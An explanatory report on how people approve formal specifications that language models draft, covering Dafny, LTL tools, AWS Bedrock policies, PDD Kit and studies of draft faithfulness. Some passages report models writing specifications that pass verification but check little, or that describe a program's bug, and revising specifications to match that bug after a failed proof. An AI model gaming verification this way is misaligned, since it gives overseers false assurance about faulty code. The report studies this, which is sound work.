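# Human approval of formal specifications drafted by language models, compared with human authorship

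## What a formal specification is, and what it means to write or approve one

A formal specification is a statement of what a program must do, written in a language with exact meaning so that a machine can check the program against it. People also describe a program's purpose in comments, manuals and requests to colleagues, but these are open to interpretation, and no tool can prove that code agrees with them.

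A widely used kind of formal specification goes back to 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for reasoning about programs. A specification of this kind has two parts, a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition states what must be true of the input before the program runs. The postcondition states what must be true of the output afterwards, provided the input met the precondition.

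Few real programs come with a formal specification. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a set of 420 tasks that test how well language models write postconditions for open-source code, attributes this to the time and expertise that writing specifications takes and the mistakes people make doing it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can reduce this work by drafting a formal specification from a request in ordinary language. A person then only has to read the draft and accept or reject it.

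### Preconditions, postconditions and verifiers

A verifier is a program that proves or refutes that code meets its specification for every input the precondition allows. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. Its beginners' guide gives the example of a method that takes two integers, x and y, and returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`. The postcondition is `less < x < more`. Dafny correctly reports an error, because y may be zero or negative. Adding the precondition that y is greater than zero removes the error. Callers must then ensure that y is positive, which Dafny also checks by proof, and the method's code must satisfy the postcondition whenever y is positive.

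Tests are a weaker check than formal verification. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for models that write verified versions of classical algorithms, explains that a unit test checks particular values, such as whether f(3) equals 5, while a specification covers all valid inputs. Successful verification is therefore strong evidence about the code, but a failure is harder to interpret because, according to the Dafny guide, either the code and the specification disagree, or they agree and the verifier could not find the proof.

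*AlgoVeri* divides a verified program into the code, the specification and the proof material. The proof material consists of hints that help the verifier reach a proof and have no effect when the program runs. The verifier checks the code against the specification but takes the specification as given, so a person who relies on the result has to read the specification and any helper definitions it uses.

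The verifier cannot check whether a specification matches the original request, because the request is not among its inputs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass verification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The paper's test collection holds 182 pairs of a request and a Dafny specification that does not match it, and all 182 specifications pass verification. The collection's designers required them to pass, so the figure does not estimate how often such mismatches occur, but it shows that a successful proof does not rule them out. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) notes that no algorithm can guarantee the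 match, because the user's intent exists only in informal language, so only the user can judge it.

### The common-elements example

Take the request "return the elements that occur in both lists, each once". In Dafny, with `a` and `b` for the two lists and `r` for the result, a postcondition that captures it is:

```
ensures forall x :: x in r <==> (x in a && x in b)
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
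```

The first line means that a value is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The second means that no two positions in the result hold the same value (`|r|` is the length of the result, and positions count from zero). Without the second line, a result could repeat a value and still meet the specification.

Replacing `<==>` ("exactly when") with `==>` ("only if") makes the specification too weak. The first line still requires every returned element to be in both lists, but no longer requires every common element to be returned. The empty list now satisfies the specification for any input, so a program whose whole body is `r := []` passes. GPT-4 produced essentially this draft for the same task, and human reviewers graded it "strong", the best of their three grades. Lahiri then used an automated check to find that the list [4] satisfied it where the right answer was 4 and 5.

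A single change can also make the specification too strong. If the first line keeps `<==>` and the second uses `<` instead of `!=`, each element must be smaller than every later one. This still rules out duplicates, but it adds a requirement nobody asked for, that the result be in increasing order.

The table shows how the three versions treat six possible results for the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10].

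| Result | Right answer? | Faithful version | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [5, 4] | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [4] | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [4, 4, 5] | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [4, 5, 6] | no | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Whether a formula is too strong depends on the request and cannot be determined from the formula alone. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) used a similar task in an experiment with programmers, but their description asks for sorted output. For that description, the postcondition with `<` would be exactly right and the one with `!=` would be too weak.

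A single postcondition can both reject correct results and accept wrong ones. Kaufman and Murali print a faulty postcondition for their task that compares the result with a sorted list. That list contains the values from the first input list that are also in the second and that occur once in the result. For the inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the postcondition rejects it because the comparison list keeps both copies of 1 from the first list. The postcondition also accepts the empty list for every input, because no value occurs once in an empty result and so the comparison list is empty too. The line looks reasonable at a glance because it includes both lists, the sorting and a count of one.

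### Sound, complete and faithful

A specification accepts some of the possible pairs of input and output and rejects the rest. Let S be the set of pairs that the specification accepts and I the set that the requester would accept. The specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour (I ⊆ S), complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour (S ⊆ I), and faithful if it is both sound and complete (S = I). The version with `==>` is sound but incomplete, and the version with `<` is complete but unsound.

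Preconditions also affect which behaviours a specification allows. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write Dafny specifications, points out that a specification allows any behaviour when its precondition is false. The common-elements request makes sense for any two lists, so it needs no precondition. If a draft added one requiring both lists to be non-empty, the specification would demand nothing of the output when either list was empty, however good its postcondition. An approver who reads only the `ensures` lines would miss this.

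The two kinds of fault show up differently. Suppose the code is right and returns the common elements in the order of the first list. Verification against the too-strong version fails, because some inputs yield 5 before 4, and somebody has to find out why. But verification against the too-weak version succeeds, as it would for the program that always returns the empty list. A weak postcondition may still cause an error later, if other code depends on what it leaves out. The Dafny guide gives the example of a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. When Dafny checks code that calls the method, it uses the postcondition and ignores the method's body, so it cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3. Without such a caller, the gap goes unnoticed. A too-strong specification can also go unnoticed if a model writes the code to fit it and sorts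 a list that nobody wanted sorted.

An incomplete specification can still be useful, though it is dangerous to mistake it for a complete one. For example, "the result is at least zero" rules out some bugs in an absolute-value method, and a team may decide that it needs no more than that. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, treats partial specifications as low-effort guardrails, at one end of a range that extends to full descriptions of behaviour.

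Papers define these words differently. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". One of their example tasks asks for the largest position at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. A model's draft specification accepted every right answer but also accepted −1 when such a position existed. They call that draft complete but unsound; by the definitions above, it is sound but incomplete. *SpecRL* uses the words as defined above but judges a specification against the existing program, so one that described a bug exactly would count as both sound and complete. Kaufman and Murali use "correct" for what this report calls sound, so they label the postcondition for the sorted common-elements task correct even though it accepts the empty list.

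### From authorship to approval

A person and a model can divide the writing of a specification in several ways, which can be ordered by how much of the formula comes from the person.

At one end is the author, who works out and writes the whole specification. This is the traditional arrangement, and *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) still describes formal verification as proof that code meets its "human-written specifications", even though the benchmark tests whether AI can produce the code and the proof. Someone writing the common-elements postcondition has to choose between `!=` and `<`, and so has to notice that the request leaves the order open.

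One step along, the person writes and the model suggests. The model might complete a line, or propose the clause about duplicates after the person has written the one about membership. In the next arrangement, the model drafts and the person edits, changing symbols and adding or deleting clauses. At the far end, the model drafts and the person only approves. An approver accepts or rejects a draft in which somebody or something else made every choice.

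Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar progression for AI systems that carry out tasks. They name five roles for the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the system for help, and a collaborator can edit the system's work directly. A consultant can ask for changes but may be unable to make them. An approver signs off on consequential actions or removes obstacles, and an observer can only watch or switch the system off. In their example of a written report, the system asks a consultant what the report should be like, but asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked. A system drafting a specification would likewise ask a consultant "does the order matter?" but show an approver a formula that already contains `<`. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver's role.

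Such scales are much older than language models. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels of automation, including one near the middle at which the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which reprints the list, objects to using a single scale because a system can have a high level of automation and a high level of human control at once. The same objection applies to specifications, because a scale that orders procedures by who does the writing doesn't measure how much control the person keeps. It is easier to establish who typed a formula than who understands it, and an approver who tries a draft on a dozen possible outputs may understand it better than an author who wrote in a hurry.

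Evidence about where everyday work falls on the scale comes mainly from specifications in ordinary language. Programmers now write these, or have them written, before a coding agent produces the code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. In nearly all cases, the agent drafted the specification, while the person supplied the intent and reviewed the result. Most of those who used the tools, rather than built them, read the specifications only in part or had other agents review them. For *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a course in which 18 pairs of students had to specify each part of an application before generating it. The students were supposed to write the specifications and leave the code to agents, but agents wrote 69% of the specifications, sometimes from a prompt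 of a few words. Only 39% of the students who answered a survey thought they could write down what a system must do with verifiable criteria. One course and 21 interviews are limited evidence, and none of these specifications was formal. But a formula is harder to read than a page of English, so there is little reason to expect people to read formal specifications more closely.

Writing a specification may also help the writer understand the task. The Dafny guide says that writing annotations can deepen one's understanding of the code, and a practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that authoring a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Other practitioners in the same study got that benefit from reading an agent's draft, which showed them how the agent had interpreted the request and what they had not yet decided. These are impressions, and nobody in either source measured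 whether the resulting specifications were better.

The first question is whether people who read and accept a model's draft end up with a faithful specification as often as people who write their own. Where they don't, the second question is whether reviewing the draft differently can make up the difference.

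## How current tools draft a specification and ask for approval

Tools that draft formal specifications differ mostly in what they show the approver. nl2spec, a research tool from 2023, breaks the formula into pieces and matches each piece with a phrase of the request. Amazon's Bedrock service adds invented situations, which the approver marks as possible or impossible. PDD Kit, a prototype from November 2026, asks the approver to approve a plain-language record of what a team wants and leaves the formal text to machines. The approver reads less of the formula with each successive tool, so more depends on how well the material they read instead represents it.

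### nl2spec: a formula in pieces

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to translate one-sentence requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how a system may behave over time. LTL suits systems that keep running, such as controllers, which have no final output for a postcondition to describe. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of system states, one for each time step. `G` means "at every step from now on", `X` means "at the next step" and `U` means "until". The symbols `&`, `|`, `!` and `->` stand for "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then".

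The user supplies a sentence, and the model translates it into a formula. One example sentence requires that two grants never hold at the same time until this is allowed, which the model translates as `G((!(g0 & g1)) U a)`. The model also lists pairs that match a phrase with its part of the formula, such as "do not hold at the same time" with `!(g0 & g1)`. The tool runs the model several times, three in the published tests, and scores each pair by how many runs produced it. The score measures agreement between runs, so a misreading that recurs in every run gets the top score.

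A user who dislikes the formula changes, deletes or adds pairs, or picks an alternative from a menu. There is no separate step for rejecting a draft. The corrected pairs go back to the model, which writes a new formula, and this repeats until the user approves. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model first wrote `G(a & b)`, which requires both to hold all the time. Changing the piece for "b holds as well" to `-> b` fixed it. The user is therefore partly an editor, correcting fragments that the model assembles into a formula.

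Some corrections depend on knowledge that only the requester has. An expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant that b holds either at once or one step later. The model translated this as b holding exactly two steps later. A third reading, that b holds at both of the next two steps, seems at least as natural, but it matches neither the expert's intended meaning nor the model's translation.

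A user who checks the pairs one by one may miss other errors, which lie in how the pieces fit together. In LTL, `U` requires the awaited event to happen. The formula about the two grants therefore also requires that permission keep coming for as long as the system runs, and a system that never gives permission violates it even if it never makes both grants at once. Cosler and colleagues call the translation correct, and the requester may have expected permission to come. But this requirement is not clear from the English sentence, and a user who checks the pair about the grants will find nothing wrong with that pair.

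People reading formulas can also raise false alarms. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote `(a U b) | G a` and the model wrote `a U (b | G a)`. The two formulas accept the same traces, because each is true exactly when a holds until b holds or a holds forever. Cosler and colleagues nevertheless present the difference as an ambiguity for the user to resolve by adding parentheses.

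To test the tool, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard for a model to translate, with a formula for each, and collected 36. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 of them (44.4%) as the expert intended. Editing the pairs raised this to 31 (86.1%). Of the 20 sentences Codex first got wrong, 15 needed at most three rounds of editing and five had to be translated by hand. With GPT-3.5-turbo, editing raised the number only from 12 to 21.

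Cosler and colleagues call their work with the experts a user study, but that work produced only the set of sentences and formulas. They made the edits themselves, with the experts' formulas to compare against. The 86.1% therefore shows how many drafts someone can repair through the pairs when the right answer is available. A real approver doesn't have the right answer and has to notice that a draft is wrong before repairing it. Cosler and colleagues also state that checking pairs is much easier than rewriting a formula, but they measured neither.

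### ARTEMIS: traces in place of formulas

Two of nl2spec's developers, Daniel Mendoza and Caroline Trippel, later worked on ARTEMIS, a tool that doesn't require people to read formulas. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) argue that inspecting a specification, even piece by piece, "can be as hard as writing" one. Judging whether a single trace is acceptable is often easier. Their tool changes both what the model writes and what the person checks.

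The model now splits the requirement into fragments and offers several readings of each in a restricted form of English, which a fixed procedure, rather than the model, turns into LTL. Under one aviation requirement, exceeding sensor limits shall "latch an autopilot pullup" under certain conditions. The model offers two readings of the part about limits, with the response due either when the limit is first exceeded or at every step at which it is exceeded. It offers nine readings of the part about the pull-up, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually".

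The user first checks that the fragments together preserve the requirement and that each could fit a field of the restricted English, such as a condition or a timing. If either check fails, the user can correct a fragment or have the model start again. ARTEMIS then looks for traces on which the remaining readings disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each one. For example, a trace might show the sensor over its limit for two steps, with a response only at the first. Accepting that trace rules out the reading "at every step", and rejecting it rules out "when first exceeded". If two formulas mean the same thing, as in the nl2spec example with the parentheses, no such trace exists, so the user has nothing to accept or reject.

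ARTEMIS chooses traces that split the remaining readings as evenly as possible, so either answer removes about half. For n readings, this usually takes about log₂ n questions. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, compares readings in pairs and may need n − 1. For the nine readings of the pull-up, ARTEMIS needed three questions, while LTLTalk could need eight. TiCoder, a tool for ordinary code, also asks people about examples, in the form of tests.

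Mendoza and colleagues compared ARTEMIS and LTLTalk on 218 requirements for medical ventilators, robots, aircraft and other systems. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The average difference was smaller. LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS overall, and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than ten candidate formulas. ARTEMIS's traces were also simple, with 3.33 variables on average.

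However, no person answered the questions. A program accepted or rejected each trace according to a formula that an expert had approved, so the experiment counted the questions needed when every answer is right. A person who gives one wrong answer discards the intended reading, and the remaining questions can then only distinguish between wrong readings.

Correct answers do not guarantee a faithful result either, because the user can only choose between readings that the model has proposed. For 31 of the 218 requirements, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no reading in 1,000 attempts that an expert would accept. For the comparison, Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates. An ordinary user has no expert formulas to add, so for those requirements they could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula. Newer models probably fail on fewer requirements.

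### Automated Reasoning policies in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built approval into a commercial product. Since August 2025, Bedrock, its service for running AI models, has included Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a set of formal rules that AWS calls a policy. This policy is the specification, and it sets out what the chatbot may truthfully state about, for example, parental leave or mortgages. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only report their findings, leaving the customer's application to show the answer, rewrite it or ask for clarification.

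The customer supplies a document and can describe its intended use, with sample questions and answers. The service turns the document into rules, variables such as an applicant's credit score, and types that list the values a variable may take. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives a document limit of 122,880 tokens, or up to about 100 pages. A document that long contains far more text than the single sentences nl2spec takes, and checking every rule against it by hand would be slow.

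AWS has added two aids for comparing the rules with the document. Since February 2026, reviewers have been able to see references from rules and variables to the original text (AWS, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). A fidelity report, described in AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyFidelityReport*, lists the statements behind each rule and variable and gives two scores from 0 to 1. The coverage score indicates how much of the document the policy represents, and the accuracy score indicates how faithfully the rules reflect it. The report automatically compares formal text with its source, as claimcheck does for Dafny specifications.

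#### Marking scenarios as possible or impossible

Reviewers can also check a policy by judging example scenarios. Each scenario gives every variable a value, in a combination that the drafted rules allow. The reviewer marks it thumbs up if it could really happen and thumbs down if it could not. The service first shows the scenarios most likely to be wrong, and AWS recommends reviewing scenarios as the first test for anyone who is not an expert in logic. Reviewers can choose to see a scenario in formal notation.

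AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a company that grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months of tenure. The service might show this scenario:

```
isFullTime = true
tenureMonths = 3
eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

The reviewer should mark it thumbs down and explain that employees need at least 12 months. AWS attributes such a scenario to a missing or incorrect rule. One draft that would produce it is:

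```
isFullTime and tenureMonths >= 12  ==>  eligibleForParentalLeave
```

This looks like the sentence in the handbook, but it only guarantees that such employees are eligible and leaves everyone else's eligibility open. An employee with three months of tenure doesn't meet the condition, so the rule allows any value for their eligibility. This is the same mistake as writing `==>` for `<==>` in the common-elements example, and the reviewer can see it in the scenario without knowing what either symbol means.

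After a thumbs down, the service proposes a rule change based on the reviewer's explanation and shows it for acceptance. The change may not fix the whole problem. For example, a new rule that nobody with under 12 months is eligible would remove the rejected scenario and match the explanation, but a part-time employee with 24 months could still be eligible. The reviewer would discover this only through another scenario or test.

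Scenarios are also better at exposing rules that are too weak than rules that are too strong. Suppose the handbook lets managers grant leave to part-time employees at their discretion, and the draft forbids it. Because the service builds scenarios from the draft, every part-time employee it shows will be ineligible, and the reviewer will rightly mark each of these scenarios as possible.

To find that error, the reviewer has to do part of an author's work by thinking of the missing case and writing a test for it. A test consists of a possible chatbot answer, optionally the question before it, and the result the policy should give. Here the answer might be that a part-time employee can get leave. The expected result would be "satisfiable", meaning true under some conditions, but the draft would return "invalid".

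Tests also cover a step that scenarios skip, in which language models translate a chatbot's answer into the policy's variables so that the rules can apply. The models might turn "2 years" into `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24, and then even a faithful rule gives the wrong result. If the models disagree too much, the service reports the translation as ambiguous. A "valid" result covers only the claims that the models translated, so parts of an answer may go unchecked even when the policy has been approved.

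#### Approving automatic repairs

In June 2026 AWS automated much of the repair work with two workflows, announced in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). One changes rules when tests fail, and the other rewrites descriptions of variables that models interpret in different ways. Before this, a subject expert might have spent several rounds diagnosing a policy of 10 to 30 rules and editing its formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* says that this now takes "a single review-and-approve step", so the expert approves edits instead of making them.

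In AWS's worked example, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for leave. The test expects "invalid", but the policy returns "valid" because it grants leave after six months and has no rule excluding part-time employees. The user supplies the source document and can add an instruction, such as asking for a rule that makes part-time employees ineligible. The service checks possible changes to the policy against the saved tests, revises the changes if tests still fail, and presents the result.

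The approver sees each new, edited or deleted rule in formal logic, the old and new wording of variables, and the result of every saved test before and after the change. The tool writes the changes to the working draft of the policy only if the approver accepts them.

AWS calls the test results the most important indicator on the screen and advises that if the failing tests now pass and the others still do, "you can accept with confidence". But passing these tests is little evidence that the policy handles other cases correctly, because the service has already adjusted its proposal to pass them. In the example, where the policy has four tests, a rule excluding part-time employees with under 12 months of service would fix the failing test but still wrongly admit part-time employees who have served longer. The source document and the user's instruction make such a narrow repair less likely,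 but a user would catch it only by reading the new rule or by writing another test after the proposal.

AWS also recommends generating a fidelity report after accepting a change and comparing it with the previous report. A lower accuracy score suggests that the change made the specification less faithful to the document. This check is more independent than the saved tests, but it comes after the approval.

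AWS is extending the approach from chatbots' answers to agents' actions. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, describes a service, in preview since December 2026, that turns a customer's written policies into enforced rules for AI agents. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports that a language model drafts the rules and a solver checks them. It quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

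### PDD Kit: approving intent

PDD Kit, short for proof-driven development, comes from Microsoft Research and GitHub's research group, GitHub Next. In *PDD Kit*, Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) observe that coding agents can produce tens or hundreds of thousands of lines in one sitting, and that reviewers end up skimming and approving them. They therefore want people to review what the software should do, and a verifier to check the code.

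A team states its intent in ordinary language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens". The tool analyzes the existing code and uses what its makers call decision cards to present the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It records the answers in an intent artifact, a document that links the team's intent to the formal specification. The plan also marks a trusted boundary between what the tool will prove and what must be assumed, such as an outside cryptography library. Two reviewers must approve.

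Where possible, parts of the intent become preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. An agent writes the code, and Verus checks it against these conditions. Tests cover the trusted parts, and a language model looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. If the specification contradicts itself, the team receives the contradiction as a new decision to make. If a reviewer withholds approval, the plan stays at the planning stage, where the team can revise the intent. People receive the finished code with receipts that list what Verus proved and which parts rely on tests.

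Lavaee and colleagues warn against simply asking a model to prove its own code correct. They say a model that writes its own specification tends to choose statements that pass verification but rule out almost nothing. They call this "vibe verification" and consider a successful proof of the wrong specification more harmful than no proof, because people may mistake it for assurance. They give no figures for how often models write such specifications.

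Agreeing on intent first gives the model something definite to formalize, but the problem remains because a model still helps turn that intent into Verus clauses. Lavaee and colleagues say that users need no background in formal methods, so the two approvers may never read those clauses. If the clause about admin tokens covered logging in but not renewing an expired session, the sentence they approved would not reveal the omission. The model that searches for gaps might find it, but that check also relies on a model.

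Approvers can also misread plain language. A Verus postcondition for the example might be `token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin`. A login system that never issues an admin token satisfies both this postcondition and the English sentence "only admin accounts get admin tokens", but somebody who reads the sentence may well assume that admin accounts do get them. A good decision card would include a question about whether they should.

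The evidence that the procedure works is still thin. GitHub Next lists PDD Kit as a prototype, and a chart of how it shifts human time from reading code to reviewing intent has a note that the proportions are illustrative. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Microsoft Research post, describes a trial limited to the login logic of Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust. The trial exposed existing bugs, and the proof ruled out login defects relative to the specification. The developer reread only the intent, not each line of the generated code. The summary mentions no separate test of whether the specification was faithful.

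### What each approver reads

| Tool | What the person supplies | What the approver reads | What a rejection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| nl2spec | One sentence | The formula, and pairs of a phrase and a piece of formula | The user corrects pairs and the model writes a new formula |
| ARTEMIS | One requirement | Fragments of the requirement, then short traces | Rejecting a trace eliminates the readings that allow it |
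| Bedrock, new policy | A document | Scenarios, with rules, source references and a fidelity report available | The service proposes a change to the rules |
| Bedrock, automatic repair | A document, tests and optional instructions | Changed rules in formal logic, changed descriptions and test results | The policy stays as it was |
| PDD Kit | Intent and answers to questions | Decision cards and the intent artifact | The plan stays at the planning stage |

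None of the tools' makers has published a measurement of how often approvers miss errors in a draft. Measuring this would mean giving approvers drafts with known errors and counting how many they accept. AWS advertises "up to 99%" accuracy, but that figure measures how well the checks detect correct chatbot answers once a policy exists, not how often reviewers approve a wrong rule. AWS also limits the figure to answers that translate into formal logic without ambiguity.

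## How often model drafts are wrong, and how often specifications written by people are

In recent studies that checked model drafts for faithfulness, the share that passed ranged from about 25% to 96%. The low figure comes from drafts written alongside faulty code, and the high one from drafts that had already passed a set of tests. Far fewer studies report error rates for specifications written by people. In the most direct comparison, experts and models scored similarly, but the scores depend so heavily on the checking method that they are not error rates.

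### Drafts that are sound but not complete

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues made one of the early measurements in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). They asked three models to write postconditions for 164 short Python problems. They counted a postcondition as sound if it accepted the output of a known correct program on every test input, an average of 775 per problem. To measure completeness, they had GPT-3.5 write wrong programs for each problem, with a median of 55, and counted how many each sound postcondition rejected.

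GPT-4 did best, and its results depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for the whole behaviour, 63% of the postconditions were sound and 35% rejected every wrong program. When the prompt asked for only one aspect, 77% were sound but 9% rejected every wrong program.

One problem asks for a function that replaces spaces with underscores and long runs of spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4's attempt at a full postcondition was wrong. A simpler one it wrote required only that the result contain no spaces. That condition is sound, but a program that always returns an empty string would satisfy it.

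Some clauses make a draft longer without making it much stronger. Endres and a colleague labelled 900 of GPT-4's simpler postconditions by hand and found that nearly half checked the type of the result, for example that it is a whole number. Postconditions with such checks rejected 27% of the wrong programs on average, compared with 89% for those that set part of the result equal to some expression.

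Ambiguous requests also caused errors. One problem requires a function that removes duplicates from a list. Its writer wanted [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 3, 4], with both copies of 2 removed, but many people would expect one copy to stay. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, and the request doesn't show which reading is correct.

GPT-3.5 wrote some of the wrong programs while trying to solve the problem, and others when prompted to include a mistake. Postconditions caught the accidental mistakes less often than the deliberate ones, so a test that uses only deliberate mistakes can make a specification look more complete than it is.

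GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the trade-off is still a reason to measure soundness and completeness separately, because a model can raise its score on one by writing specifications that require less of the program.

### Drafts written alongside faulty code

A model that drafts a specification often sees the program as well as the request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when that program may be wrong. They used 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 human-written C solutions, 500 correct and 903 incorrect. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro drafted specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then checked the programs against the drafts.

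When a program is wrong, verification fails if the specification is faithful, but it can also fail because the specification is wrong or the proof is hard. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues ran each draft specification on up to 40 test cases and recorded which outputs it rejected. The table shows the results for the 903 wrong programs, with the requirement and the code as input.

| Result | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
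|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: verification fails, and the draft fits the requirement | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong: verification fails, but the draft does not fit the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled: verification succeeds because the draft describes the faulty program | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak: verification succeeds because the draft asks too little | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclear | 82 | 303 | 116 |
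| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

About a quarter of the drafts from each of the three models were faithful. An approver would probably see a better selection, because a drafting tool can discard drafts that are not valid ACSL. Excluding invalid and unclear drafts raises the faithful share to about 55% for each model.

Both figures are rough. A draft counted as faithful if verification failed and the draft rejected more than 40% of the wrong outputs in the tests. The rule did not check whether a draft also rejected correct outputs, so some of the drafts counted as faithful may be too weak or too strong. The automatic method may also miss faithful drafts. People judged 41 of 150 drafts faithful, while the automatic method found 29. The gap was widest for GPT-5.5, which tends to write complex drafts that the tests could not classify. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and newer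 models, or the same ones with reasoning on, would probably do better.

The misled and weak drafts are the most dangerous because they lead the verifier to certify a faulty program. This happened for 4% of the wrong programs with GPT-5.5 and 9% with GPT-5.4-mini. For every model, misled drafts, which describe the bug as if it were the intended behaviour, outnumbered weak ones.

False assurance was most frequent for the simplest code. With GPT-5.4-mini's drafts, 29 of the 72 incorrect programs without branches passed verification, compared with 4 of the 307 with nested loops. But with the same kind of input, verification also failed for all 172 correct programs with nested loops, so the lower rate there does not mean that the model wrote better specifications for complicated programs.

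For the 500 correct programs, Wang and colleagues report only how often verification succeeded, which does not measure faithfulness. Verification succeeded for 23% of drafts when the models had only the code, 18% when they had both the code and the requirement, and 9% when they had the requirement and the program's inputs and result type but not the rest of the code.

Showing the model the requirement as well as the code can lower the success rate. In one example, the task is to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows by one border at a time, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the count border by border, as the requirement does, and the verifier could not prove that this equals the formula. The copied specification passes but checks very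 little, because it would have repeated any error in the program's formula.

The models revised their drafts over several rounds, using the verifier's messages and another model's judgement. The share of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose from 25% to 29%, though GPT-5.5's share peaked after the first revision and then fell. When the program is wrong, verification should fail, but a model may treat the failure as a defect in the specification and change it to match the bug.

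Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method that produces no formal specification. It has a model describe in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program, then decide whether the program meets its requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, this method with GPT-5.5 accepted 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the incorrect ones. Using GPT-5.5's formal drafts from the basic prompt, the verifier could prove only 25% of the correct programs. This suggests that the model often understood the requirement but had trouble expressing it in a form the verifier could use. However, HoarePrompt's verdict is not a proof, and the method leaves no formal specification for a person to approve.

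### Drafts compared with experts' specifications

Two other studies compared drafts with specifications that experts had written for the same tasks, and both found much closer agreement.

Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, built a tool called SpecVerify and tested it on nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin, including an airspeed monitor and part of an autopilot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 58 requirements and the matching C code and turned each requirement into a formal property. By the researchers' own comparison, 46 of the 58 properties (79%) were logically equivalent to those that an earlier team of experts had written by hand for CoCoSim, a NASA verification tool. The earlier team had expressed only 54 of the requirements, so the model's properties matched theirs for 46 of the 54 comparable requirements, or 85%.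 ChatGPT's output was too poor to compare in this way. The paper also reports that the verifier managed to check 46.5% of the properties, but this figure doesn't measure how many were right.

A draft that disagreed with the experts was not always wrong. In one case, the experts assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero. The requirements document did not state this, so the model left it out. In another, the document's description of how three redundant signals outvote a faulty one was partly incorrect, and the model followed it.

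The experts also made a mistake in one property for a control system. They connected a constant 0 instead of an operation that adds one, so verification would have ignored cases in which an input exceeded 50. A study that treats the experts' version as the right answer would mark a correct draft of this property as wrong.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement between models' and experts' specifications, in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a set of 110 Dafny programs, each with working code, a description in comments, and tests. The models could revise their drafts over several rounds using the verifier's error messages. Their final preconditions and postconditions were equivalent to the experts' for 106 of the 110 programs (96%).

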